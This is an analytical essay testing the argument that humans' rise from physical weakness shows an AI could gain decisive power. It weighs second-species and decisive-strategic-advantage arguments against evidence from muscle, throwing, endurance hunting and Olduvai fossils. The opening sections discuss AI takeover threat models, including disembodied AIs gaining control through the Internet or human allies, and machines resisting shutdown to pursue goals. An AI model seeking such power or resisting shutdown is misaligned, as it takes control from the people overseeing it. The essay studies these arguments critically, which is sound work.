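# Whether a physically weak species can gain decisive power through technology alone

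## What is the argument from unarmoured humans?

The argument from unarmoured humans infers the powers of minds in general from the history of one species. Humans have no armour, claws or venom, yet they decide how much land most large animals have to live on, and they have driven many species extinct. Several writers conclude that a creature that looks harmless can gain control of the world by using intelligence and tools. Some add that a capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) could gain the same control without a body. The evidence for the first claim comes from biology, archaeology and history. The second claim relies on an analogy between humans and machines, and even people who like the analogy disagree about how strong it is.

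Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a vivid version of the argument in a 2007 essay, *The Power of Intelligence*. He imagines someone observing life on Earth five million years ago. Predators have teeth and claws, their prey have shells, horns and poisons, and each side has countered the other's advances for so long that no species looks able to win outright. Then the ancestors of humans appear, whom Yudkowsky calls "Squishy Things". The observer thinks it absurd to expect much of them. They would need steel to cut stone, but they cannot excrete it and will not find it lying about. Their bodies cannot get nearly hot enough to melt metal, and their fingers are far too big to handle DNA. The observer thinks evolution would need at least another ten million years before they could fly between continents.

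The observer's verdict is wrong, even though every one of those facts about the body is correct. The observer considered only what soft fingers can do directly, but humans used simple tools to make better ones until they had furnaces and laboratories. The observer also assumed that humans could advance only at the pace of genetic change, which inventions do not have to wait for.

Yudkowsky then applies the story to people who think an AI could do nothing interesting over the Internet until someone builds it a robot body. In his view, they repeat the observer's mistake of considering only what the machine can do directly. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the lack of a body as proof of harmlessness, but it does not show how an AI could begin to act on the physical world. Humans could at least pick up a stone with their soft fingers, and the essay leaves open whether an Internet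 connection gives a machine a comparable starting point.

The essay also uses the word "intelligence" very broadly. Yudkowsky answers the remark that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that guns had to be invented. He also counts charisma, because it resides in the brain, and money, because humans imagined it into existence. This broad definition blocks many easy objections, but it also makes the claim that intelligence explains human success hard to test. If everything a brain does is intelligence, hardly any human achievement could count against the claim.

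He expects readers to balk at the variety of what he claims one power can do, and he lists promises that sound wrong together: a trip to Mars, a unified theory of physics, cures for cancer and ageing, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread). But a proof, unlike a trip to Mars, doesn't require building anything, so even a machine that produced one would be little evidence of what a mind can do to the physical world.

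### The second species argument

Set out as premises, the same line of thought goes by the name of the second species argument. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote it up in 2024 in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a group that studies the future of AI ("x-risk" is existential risk, a danger to humanity's whole future). Slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. When humans and other animals want the same land, what humans want tends to prevail.
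2. The main reason is that humans have superior cognitive abilities.
3. Therefore, if another "species" turns up that outdoes humans cognitively, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what could have made that future worth having will be lost.
4. AI will become that species.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans win contests over land, but the reason they win is less settled. Grace and her co-authors note the obvious rival explanation, that humans owe their position to knowledge they share and store through culture, not to individual cleverness. The argument depends most on its "therefore", which turns the cause of one outcome into a rule for all minds. On the same page, they point out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense.

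MIRI gives an anatomical reason for the forecast that AI will overtake humans. The human birth canal could not widen much further without hindering upright walking, and this held back the evolution of larger brains. Giving an AI ten times the computing power, however, sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips.

It is also unclear which abilities matter for gaining power. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over us. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, dismisses this objection, but he answers a related, more careful one in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). The technology writer Kevin Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings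 of digits, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Humans dominate chimpanzees anyway, so a species can dominate without being ahead on every dimension. Russell's reply leaves open which dimensions matter.

Richard Ngo gives a better version of the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Ngo argues that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. He expects AIs to eventually surpass humans at those tasks, and if the AIs do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. This version does not apply to calculators, which cannot do those tasks. It also gives coordination equal weight with technology, which fits poorly with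 the idea of winning by technology alone.

Ngo thinks even this version relies on vague concepts, so he expands it into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future as a result. By the conclusion of his report, he has qualified the last claim. A gap in intelligence does not by itself determine whether the AIs gain control, which also depends on how fast development goes, how transparent the systems are, what constraints people put on them and how well humans cooperate politically.

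Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside substantially more intelligent machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019), as quoted in a Cato Institute review, he recalls that about ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already drawn the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), but he noted that humans have an advantage because "we get to make the first move", whereas gorillas did not design humans.

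In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise and one conclusion. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it as an intuition pump when he has only two sentences. He is right to be modest, because the argument can make the worry vivid but cannot show that intelligence turns into power. The premise already assumes that AGIs would be more powerful than humans, so anyone who doubts that superior thinking brings superior power will reject it.

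The argument is still in use. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, open their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a chapter called "Humanity's Special Power", according to the book's online supplement. The book's main claim, according to the AI Frontiers summary (2025), is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

All of these writers' arguments need more than ability, because an agent that could dominate might not want to. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, therefore treats the claim that superhuman systems would be goal-directed as a separate step. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun doubt that machines would seek power unless people built in the urge. Russell answers that almost any goal gives a machine reason to prevent a shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is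 switched off. The human case is mostly evidence about ability, though Ngo credits human success partly to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive".

### What a single case can establish

Some people conclude from the human example only that physical weakness does not rule out dominance. Others draw the stronger conclusion that greater intelligence makes dominance likely, or the still stronger one that it makes dominance quick.

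One example is enough to support the cautious conclusion that a physically weak species can come to dominate, because it refutes the universal claim that none can. Humans are such an example only if early humans really were weak and humans really do dominate. Even Klotz (2026), who attacks the assumption that general intelligence is supremely valuable in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that intelligence gives them extraordinary power to get things done.

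Likelihood is different, because it is a matter of frequency. To estimate it, we would want to know how many clever lineages there have been and what share of them came to dominate. Call that share *p*, and suppose we start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If a single lineage, picked at random, turns out to dominate, the best estimate of *p* rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but we still know very little about *p*, because the range that holds 95% of the probability stretches from about 0.16 to 0.99.

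Humans are also a biased sample, because the species that asks why one species rules the others is one with writing, cities and time to spare. Such a species would probably be dominant whether *p* was 0.9 or 0.001. If so, observing our own dominance is about equally probable for every value of *p* and barely changes the estimate. Evidence for the bolder conclusion has to come from elsewhere, such as other clever animals or contests between human societies with unequal tools.

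Klotz worries about a different bias, in the choice of yardstick. Humans judge success by technology and control over the environment, which are what intelligence is good at producing. He prefers to ask how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have been around for over 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. This seems a good reason not to call intelligence the best strategy in evolution. It is a weaker objection to a claim about power, since horseshoe crabs have lasted without controlling other species. But humans have existed for only 300,000 years, and for most of that time they had nothing like today's control, so their record is too short to show whether that control is stable.

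The human case is least helpful on the question of speed, partly because "quick" depends on the timescale. Yudkowsky's observer expects intercontinental flight to take at least ten million more years. If the story starts five million years ago, as its opening suggests, the observer was wrong by a factor of about two, which is a fairly small error. The more serious mistake was failing to expect that nearly all the visible change would come at the end. Vinding (2020) stresses in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the great human leap did not come soon after the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. Human technology has developed astonishingly fast compared with genetic evolution, but only after the same species had spent a very long time with little to show for its intelligence. We can't tell from a single history how much of that delay another kind of mind could skip.

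### Influence, control and domination

"Dominance" has at least two meanings in these arguments. *Ecological dominance* is a species' ability to shape the habitats, numbers and survival of other species, whether or not it intends to. *Decisive power* is a stronger form, in which one party has enough control that the others together can no longer prevent it from getting its way.

Ecological dominance does not require a mind. Cyanobacteria, as Klotz mentions, put the oxygen into Earth's atmosphere and so made all later oxygen-breathing life possible. Few human effects on other species are as large, and the bacteria had no aims. We therefore cannot tell what intelligence does from the scale of human impact alone. Cases where people achieved a result they wanted, such as eradicating smallpox, are better evidence. The AI Impacts premise about land is also closer to decisive power because it concerns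 whose desires prevail. Even so, the word "together" has rarely mattered between humans and animals, because gorillas and elephants do not form alliances against people. Humans who faced a rival could try to form one, and we cannot predict how that would go from human control over animals.

Bostrom calls the top of the scale a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other relevant factors that is big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether a lead is big enough depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry adds that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it, because the winner might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

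*Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion in Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, shows how high that bar is. One participant, Joshua Fox, suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb, if it had been willing to use the weapon without restraint. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States had come to dominate the world, it would have been hard for any small group involved to do the same. None of these claims can be checked, but the bomb gave its owner about as large a technical lead as any in history, and well-informed people could still disagree about whether it would have been enough.

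The same discussion shows why speed matters so much to the argument. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a billion-dollar project that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Slower gains would give everyone else time to improve too, and in that case he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

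### What "technology alone" excludes

Winning by technology alone means succeeding through tools and knowledge, without help from some other factor. Writers differ, often without noticing, on which factor they are ruling out.

On the mildest reading, "unarmoured" means only lacking a strong body, and this reading fits humans. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), people are neither the fastest nor the toughest creatures, and stand out for how far they have gone beyond what an individual can do. They still had plenty of other help, including their hands, one another, and eventually enormous numbers.

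A stricter version of the claim rules out help from numbers, allies, and lucky accidents such as an epidemic among the enemy. It would need an example of a small party that beat a large one because its tools were better. Human dominance over animals doesn't qualify, since it rests on billions of people who trade and cooperate. In Grace's reading group, Fox proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down large empires. Others objected that disease had contributed greatly to the victories and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI would have local help as well, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. That is a reasonable point about the danger, but an AI that won because a human army fought for it would not have won through technology alone.

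The third reading removes the body altogether, and Yudkowsky needs this reading for his remark about robots. Attackers without bodies can still be numerous. The Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* presents a scenario in which AIs are no cleverer than people but quickly come to rival human civilisation in total population and resources. It compares them to a huge and growing set of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation through the Internet. The human past contains no direct precedent for this reading, because every tool from the first stone flake to the gene laboratory began with somebody's hands.

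## Were early humans physically weak?

Yudkowsky's "Squishy Things" have soft bodies and no natural weapons, which describes human skin, nails and teeth fairly well but not the human body as a whole. Humans are weaker than other apes of the same weight, though by much less than popular accounts suggest, and they can throw hard, grip small tools firmly and run for hours in the heat. Some of their weaknesses may also have developed after the first tools, in which case technology partly caused the weakness it made up for.

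### Muscle

Muscle rarely fossilises, so researchers compare living humans with living apes to infer what changed after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, seven or eight million years ago. Chimpanzees' reputation for enormous strength dates from tests in the 1920s, in which they seemed three to four times as strong as men relative to body weight. The review *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* recommends scepticism about these results because the tests' methods were flawed and later work did not replicate them. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* reports a test in which 42 humans, five chimpanzees and six macaques pulled adjustable weights with their arms and legs. Both other species outperformed the humans, by nearly twofold on average.

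In 2017 Matthew O'Neill, Brian Umberger and colleagues reviewed earlier pulling and jumping tests, corrected for differences in subjects and procedures, and estimated that chimpanzees perform about 1.5 times as well as humans, weight for weight. To find the cause, they isolated single chimpanzee muscle fibres and measured how hard each could pull and how fast it could shorten, according to UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee ‘Super Strength’ and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution*. Fibres of the same type performed much the same in both species.

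Chimpanzee and human muscles differed in their mix of fibres. Fast-twitch fibres are more powerful than slow-twitch fibres but tire sooner. About two-thirds of the chimpanzee fibres were fast-twitch, roughly twice the human share by Umberger's account, and chimpanzee fibres were also longer. In a computer model of whole muscles that included these differences, a chimpanzee muscle produced about 1.35 times the dynamic force and power of a human muscle of similar size. These differences therefore explain most of the 1.5-fold gap, though perhaps not all of it.

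A muscle fibre pulls less hard the faster it shortens, and nobody had compared how steeply the force falls in humans and their closest relatives, so a difference there could have been a hidden advantage. *A Comparison of the Force-Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers* (Degens, Bobbert and Scholz, 2025) compared 49 fibres from a bonobo that had died of heart failure in a Dutch zoo with 85 from young men. The bonobo fibres pulled less hard for their thickness and had a lower top speed, but they kept more of their force as they sped up, so their power per unit of volume was about the same. Since a fast fibre delivers roughly four times the power of a slow one, the mixture of fast and slow fibres is again the most likely explanation for the difference in muscle power. This is weak evidence, however, because all the bonobo fibres came from one animal, and the study had to assume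 that bonobos have a similar mixture to chimpanzees.

Modern habits do not explain the high share of slow fibre in human muscle. In *Human and African ape myosin heavy chain content*, Queeno, Reiser and colleagues (2023) added 35 muscles from a gorilla to the comparison and found that human hip and leg muscles contain about 31 percentage points more slow fibre than those of African apes. They also pooled studies of 2,033 people who had trained, stayed in bed or flown in space. The average effects ranged from a loss of 9.3 points of slow fibre to a gain of 2.3, far less than the difference between humans and African apes.

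O'Neill's team thinks that humans lost some power because natural selection favored low-energy, repetitive movement such as long-distance walking. That seems plausible, but we can't learn from living apes when this happened, so we don't know how strong a human of two million years ago was. The deficit is modest in any case, and chimpanzees are smaller than humans on average, which narrows the gap in power between a whole chimpanzee and a whole human.

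### Throwing and gripping

Comparing early humans with the animals they had to hunt or avoid makes a better case that they were weak. *Elastic energy storage in the shoulder and the evolution of high-speed throwing* (Roach, Venkadesan and colleagues, 2013) describes hominins (members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzees') as "slow, weak" and short of natural weapons compared with other carnivores. Yet no other species throws nearly as well as humans do. A trained adult male chimpanzee throws a ball at about 20 miles per hour, according to Harvard's *The Evolution of Throwing* (2013). Baseball pitchers aged 12 or 13 routinely reach 60 to 70, and professionals pass 90. Because a ball's energy rises with the square of its speed, the child gives it at least nine times as much energy as the chimpanzee does.

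The child manages this with less powerful muscle because the shoulder works somewhat like a slingshot. The thrower strides towards the target with the arm out to the side and the elbow bent. As the torso swings round, the forearm and ball lag behind because of their inertia and twist the upper arm backwards. This stretches the tendons, ligaments and muscles that cross the shoulder and stores energy in them. When the elbow starts to straighten, the arm becomes easier to turn, the stretched tissue recoils, and the upper arm spins forward at up to 9,000 degrees per second, the fastest movement the human body makes.

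Roach and colleagues tested this account by filming 20 trained throwers with motion-capture cameras. On average, the throwers' upper arms rotated 57 degrees further back than their muscles could take them. The researchers calculated that those muscles could supply at most half the power of the forward rotation. If the stretched tissue returns 90% of its energy, recoil does about 54% of the work. A brace that restricted the backward rotation slowed the ball by 8%.

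The 90% is an assumption, and the brace had only a small effect on speed, although it blocked only part of the movement. In a later study of javelin throwers, *Energy flow in men's javelin throw and its relationship to joint load*, researchers could not tell whether energy at the joints came from recoil or from muscle. The mechanism is therefore less certain than the result. Either way, throwing lets humans hurt an animal from beyond the reach of its teeth, which matters a great deal to a species without armour that large predators hunted.

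Three features make the throw possible: a long waist that lets the torso turn separately from the hips, an upper arm bone with less twist, and a shoulder socket that faces sideways. The first two appear in *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominin genus, probably because of upright walking. All three first appear together in *Homo erectus*, about two million years ago. Researchers disagree about how well *H. erectus* threw. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* argues, against earlier doubts, that its shoulders were suited to throwing, but concedes that its upper arm bone had less twist than ours, with unknown effects on throwing.

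The weapons do not settle the matter. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* (Gärdenfors and Lombard, 2018) notes that direct evidence of wooden spears goes back only about 400,000 years. Early hominins may have thrown stones or plain sticks long before that, but a thrown stone cannot be told apart from any other stone. Spears can also be used for stabbing, which does not require a human shoulder or thumb, since chimpanzees stab at bush babies with sharpened sticks.

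To cut with a small, sharp piece of stone, the user has to hold it steady against the force of the cut. Humans do this with a precision grip, in which the tip of the thumb presses the object against the side of the index finger. The grip depends on a thumb that is long relative to the fingers and on a separate muscle, missing in chimpanzees, that bends the thumb's tip with force. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews experiments in which people with stronger precision grips cut more efficiently with stone flakes. Chimpanzees can use a precision grip, but only inefficiently. Kanzi, a bonobo that handled stone flakes, carried them in his mouth.

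Key thinks that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably already had a fairly long thumb, millions of years before the oldest known stone tools. If so, our ancestors inherited some of the anatomy that makes human hands good. This advantage would have had nothing to do with tools, and chimpanzees would have lost it.

### Running prey to exhaustion

Humans are bad sprinters. Elite runners reach about 10 metres per second and hold it for some 20 seconds, while a Thomson's gazelle can reach 26.5 metres per second (Morin and Winterhalder 2024, *Ethnography and ethnohistory support the efficiency of hunting through endurance running*). Humans compare better over several hours. Their slow-twitch muscle resists fatigue, and marathon runners can sweat up to 3.7 litres an hour. Humans have ten times as many of the sweat glands used for cooling per area of skin as chimpanzees, and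 because they have so little body hair, the sweat evaporates at the skin, where it cools best. Most other mammals rely on less effective methods such as panting.

According to the endurance pursuit hypothesis, these traits evolved because they let hominins chase animals until the animals collapsed. Typically, the prey sprints out of reach and stops to recover while the hunter catches up at a steady pace. Each time this happens, the animal lets the hunter come closer before it flees, until the hunter can walk up and kill it, often without a struggle. Killing an exhausted antelope takes little strength or weaponry, so the method would have suited weak, unarmed hunters.

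Sceptics thought that running burned too much energy to be worthwhile. Morin and Winterhalder answer with a simple model of the net food energy that a hunter gains per hour of pursuit:

*R* = (*E* − *ct*) / *t*

Here *E* is the food energy in the carcass, *c* is the energy the hunter uses per hour, and *t* is the length of the pursuit in hours. With a large animal, *E* is so much bigger than *ct* that *R* is close to *E*/*t*, so saving time matters far more than saving energy. A hunter who walks down a gemsbok, a large antelope, over 8 km at 4 km per hour gains about 60,000 kcal per hour. A hunter who runs at 10 km per hour gains about 74,500 kcal per hour, even if the chase covers twice the distance. Over 40 km, running uses only 420 kcal more than walking and saves six hours.

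Running can give a better return than walking even if it fails more often. If walkers catch their prey 80% of the time and runners only 40%, running still gives the better return as long as it takes less than half the time. This answers the objection about energy, at least for large prey, but nobody knows how often real pursuits succeeded. When Morin and Winterhalder estimated returns from 71 historical accounts, they assumed success rates of 50% and 75%. The estimated returns overlapped with those of other hunting methods, more so at the higher rate.

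The other objection was that hardly any recent foragers hunt this way. Morin and Winterhalder searched more than 8,000 documents and found 391 descriptions of such hunts from 272 locations, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Long-Distance Running May Have Evolved to Help Humans Chase Prey to Exhaustion*. The anthropologist Cara Wall-Scheffler thinks the same figures confirm that the practice was rare. The palaeoanthropologist Scott Simpson accepts that it may have been "part of the mix" but doubts that it was a large part.

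The ratio of 391 to 8,000 is a poor measure of frequency because it partly reflects what travellers and missionaries chose to write down. Better evidence comes from surveys of western North America in the 1930s and 1940s, in which ethnographers asked Native American elders about a standard list of customs. Of the 141 societies with an answer about endurance pursuits, 114 had practised them in the time of the elders' parents and grandparents. The method was therefore widespread in the region, though a yes answer doesn't show how often people used it. Among 110 sources worldwide that give some idea of frequency, 71% describe the method as common, mostly in particular seasons.

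Brill and Dyble (2025), in *The fitness costs and benefits of hunter-gatherer locomotor engagement*, searched more than 900 texts on foraging societies and also found that persistence hunting was widespread. But they estimated that an average hunt uses about 51 megajoules per person over two days, or 25.5 a day. Men among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, normally use 8 to 14 megajoules a day. A gemsbok would provide many times the 51 megajoules, but the hunter would need time to recover, so few people could hunt this way very often.

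Palaeoanthropologist Henry Bunn has a more practical objection, reported in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Excelling at Endurance Running Has Little to Do With Our Ancestors' Need*. Fast prey soon runs out of sight, and tracking it takes soft ground and open country. About 40% of the historical accounts come from forest peoples, however, which answers part of this objection. Many hoofed animals also flee in a curve, which lets a hunter cut across. One San hunter in Botswana ran 25 km after a kudu and killed it 1.5 km from where he started.

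However, the recorded hunters were expert trackers. Gärdenfors and Lombard argue that inferring an absent animal from its tracks seems to be beyond other apes, and we do not know when hominins learned to do it. The hunters also did not always rely on their bodies alone. In nearly a third of the hunts, they took advantage of snow, where snowshoes or skis gave them an edge over an animal that sank at every step.

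According to Undark (2019), the best evidence that early humans hunted this way is only that our bodies suggest we could. The new accounts add a great deal about recent people but very little about *H. erectus*. But whether early humans were physically weak depends more on their endurance than on how it evolved. Even if it came from long-distance walking or scavenging, humans could outlast much faster animals.

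### Did tools make humans weaker?

Tools may have changed the human body through gene-culture coevolution. In this process, learned practices change which genes spread through a population, and the changed bodies and brains then change the practices. In the best-known example, natural selection in several herding populations favoured people who could digest milk as adults, which made milk a more useful food. Key argues that this kind of feedback began much earlier, with stone tools.

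The case is strongest for the jaw. Experiments that Key cites show that cutting or pounding meat and plants greatly reduces the work of chewing them. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, and the smaller teeth and chewing muscles of early *Homo* came later. Hominins with sharp flakes could get by with a weaker bite, and their descendants' bites became so weak that they could no longer manage without the flakes. But tools did not force this outcome, since *Paranthropus*, a hominin that lived alongside early *Homo* and seems to have made stone tools too, kept its huge teeth and strong chewing muscles.

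Cooking could have worked in the same way, because heat softens food. But convincing evidence of cooking goes back only about 780,000 years, and *H. erectus* already had smaller teeth and a smaller gut around a million years before that. Hominins may have cooked long before they left clear traces of it, but *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* suggests that people lit the early fires to preserve and guard meat instead. Cutting tools are old enough to have started the change without fire. One well-known hypothesis is that a richer diet let the gut shrink and freed energy for a larger brain. Key adds that the larger brain would then have supported more complex ways of finding food, including better tools.

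Key suggests how projectile use might have begun, with hominins throwing stones to keep scavengers away from a carcass. Those with shoulders better suited to throwing would have kept more meat, throwing would have become worth learning, and people would eventually have shaped sticks to fly further. Key says this sequence rests on "logical conjecture". The evidence about hands is also inconclusive. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that steadies the palm under heavy loads. This projection may have made large hand-axes possible, or generations of hand-axe use may have favoured it. Hand fossils are too scarce to show which came first, and there is no Stone Age DNA to link particular genes to particular tools.

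The loop also leaves much of the weakness unexplained. Tools probably helped weaken the human bite, but there is much less reason to think they weakened human arms. The muscle studies point to selection for endurance, so human limbs may have lost power for reasons that had little to do with tools making work lighter. Large canine teeth are the nearest thing other apes have to a natural weapon, and Key mentions their reduction in the human line only in passing, as a possible result of changing social displays.

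Even so, the jaw complicates Yudkowsky's story, in which a creature is weak first and inventive afterwards. It could also support his argument, since stone flakes must have been very good substitutes for evolution to let jaws and teeth shrink. But the substitution took hundreds of thousands of years, in bodies that were adapting to the tools, so it is weak evidence that a mind could use technology without a suitable body from the start.

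### The help that the body gave

Humans are an example of success through "technology alone" if the phrase means only success without natural weapons. No human ever had a lion's teeth or a gazelle's speed, and better throwing or endurance would not have saved an unarmed person whom a lion caught. But if the phrase means that tools made up for a body with few physical abilities, humans are not an example, because early humans' bodies let them make a tool, carry it for miles and use it. *Extensive locomotor versatility across a global sample of hunter–gatherer societies* reports that foragers also climb, swim and dive to reach things they want.

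The early human body could also run on food it gathered, heal many of its own injuries and reproduce, all before anyone had invented anything. A stone flake could be simple because its user supplied the power, aim and repairs. A mind without a body would need another source for all three.

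## When did humans come to dominate other animals?

Hominins could throw stones and run for hours, and they were cutting meat from large carcasses by 2.6 million years ago, but carnivores went on eating them for most of the time since then. The clearest signs that people affected which large species survived come from the last 50,000 years. Researchers date the steps in between from scratched bones, a few wooden sticks and gaps in the fossil record, and they have recently revised several of those dates.

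### Leopards at Olduvai Gorge

Many anthropologists count *Homo habilis*, which lived in East Africa around two million years ago, as the first human species, and many have credited it with the shift from prey to predator. Marina Vegara-Riquelme, Enrique Baquedano and Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo disputed this in *Early humans and the balance of power* (2025), a study of tooth marks on two jaws from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. According to Live Science's *Leopards ate our ancient human ancestors' faces, AI analysis reveals*, the lower jaw, OH 7, belonged to a juvenile who lived about 1.85 million years ago, and the upper jaw, OH 65, to an adult from about 1.8 million years ago. Taub (2025) reports in *The First Humans Were Hunted By Leopards And Weren’t The Apex Predators* that earlier researchers had attributed the marks to hyenas scavenging corpses.

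To identify the biter, the team trained image-recognition models on photographs of marks that living carnivores had left on bone. Popular Science's *Leopards may have feasted on our earliest ancestors* puts the collection at nearly 1,500 photographs, and Rice University's *Rice anthropologist among first to use AI to uncover new clues* lists the animals as leopards, lions, hyenas, crocodiles and wolves. The models gave a probability of more than 90% that leopards made the marks on the jaws.

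The three models did not agree on every mark, however, according to *Meta-learning provides a robust framework to discern taxonomic carnivore agency* (Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues, 2025). All three gave a leopard at least 97% for the first mark on OH 7. For the second, two gave a leopard at least 95%, but the third slightly favoured a hyena. For the single mark on OH 65, one model gave a leopard 95%, another gave a leopard 46% and a hyena 44%, and the remaining one gave a wolf 75%, although the researchers rule out wolves at African sites.

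That later paper repeated the analysis with meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small sorting tasks until it can learn a new one from a few examples. This suits the problem because collections of known tooth marks are small. The team used 1,296 marks from lions, leopards, hyenas and crocodiles, dropped the wolves, and kept some images back for a final test. The earlier models had no such test. The new models identified 81 to 85% of the test marks correctly. They put the probability that a leopard made the marks on OH 7 at 88 to 100%. For OH 65, one method put a leopard at 44% and a crocodile at 43%, and the other put a leopard at 53%. The team had set 70% as its standard for a reliable result, so it advises caution about OH 65, but it still concludes that leopards preyed on both individuals.

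The case is therefore good, with some caveats, for one individual and weak for the other. The percentages measure the software's confidence when choosing among four living kinds of animal, so a sabre-toothed cat was not an option. The leopard marks came from three captive males chewing sheep legs, and fossils also suffer wear that fresh bones do not. Courtenay, Vanderesse and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision Is Not Yet the Answer to Taphonomic Equifinality*, had already retested this kind of software on three published sets of bone-mark images. It did worse on new data than earlier papers suggested, all three image sets had serious quality problems, and the researchers advised "extreme caution". The separate test in the 2025 reassessment answers part of that criticism, but the same group did the reassessment with mostly the same marks, so its agreement with the first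 study is not independent confirmation.

Even if the bite were certainly a leopard's, it would not prove that the leopard killed the juvenile. Domínguez-Rodrigo argued to Live Science that it did, because leopards eat only flesh and would have ignored a body that another carnivore had already stripped. To break the OH 7 jaw from the inside, the animal first had to remove much of the flesh and tongue, so the body must still have been meaty. This is a decent argument that the leopard got there before other carnivores, but the juvenile could already have died of an illness or a fall. Daujeard, Geraads and colleagues (2016) write in *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* that tooth marks on human bones show that an animal ate someone, but researchers cannot confidently tell from them whether it hunted or scavenged. They mention two earlier fossils that come closer to recording an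 attack, an australopithecine skull from South Africa and a piece of Neanderthal skull from Spain. Each has a pair of holes spaced like a leopard's canines.

Vegara-Riquelme and her co-authors took the two jaws to mean that *H. habilis* could not cope with a medium-sized predator and "was still more of a prey than a predator", if the two individuals were typical of the whole population. Another problem with the inference is that an animal can be both. Leopards and crocodiles still kill people in countries where people hunt them. Crocodiles were a danger at Olduvai too, according to *A New Horned Crocodile from the Plio-Pleistocene Hominid Sites at Olduvai Gorge*, which describes a hominin foot and lower leg with the split tooth marks typical of crocodiles. The bitten bones do show that making stone tools did not make hominins safe from carnivores.

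### First to the carcass

Hominins in the same gorge, at almost the same date, were also getting to meat before the big carnivores did. Cobo-Sánchez, Pizarro-Monzo and colleagues (2022), in *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo*, studied a site called DS, which is about 1.84 million years old and covers 560 square metres. Archaeologists agree that hominins were eating meat by at least 2.6 million years ago, but have argued for decades about whether early *Homo* hunted or scavenged what lions left.

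The two accounts predict different marks on the middle sections of limb bones, where much of the meat is. If lions ate first, they should have left tooth marks there while stripping the meat. If hominins ate first and then smashed the bones for marrow, most of the tooth marks should come from hyenas, which can crush bone and would have arrived later for the scraps. The team trained two models on 355 marks made by modern lions and hyenas, then applied them to the 35 tooth marks from DS. Both models assigned 32 marks to hyenas and one to a lion, but they gave different results for the other two. The lion's mark was on a piece of jaw less than two metres from a forearm that both lions and hominins had worked on, so the hominins at DS seem to have scavenged at least once.

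The tooth marks would be weak evidence on their own, because they were classified with the same kind of software that Courtenay's team criticised. The models could classify marks only as lion or hyena, which leaves out leopards and sabre-toothed cats. But the butchery marks support the same conclusion and don't depend on the software. About 10% of the meat-bearing bone pieces have cut marks, in places that match experiments in which people butchered whole carcasses, while under 2% of the bones have tooth marks. Early access to carcasses therefore seems fairly secure at this site. Cobo-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this need not mean hunting, since a group of hominins could also have driven a predator off a fresh kill.

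The researchers think the hominins that lost to leopards were a different species from those that beat lions to carcasses at the same time and place. Cobo-Sánchez and colleagues attribute DS to early *Homo erectus*, a larger species also living in East Africa by then, and the leopard study suggests the same species as the first real predator. This may well be right, but it is a guess about which species was clever enough, because neither the cut marks nor the tooth marks identify the butcher. One species could also have produced both kinds of evidence, since a group with stones and sticks might hold a carcass in daylight and still lose a child to a leopard at night.

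### Fewer large carnivores

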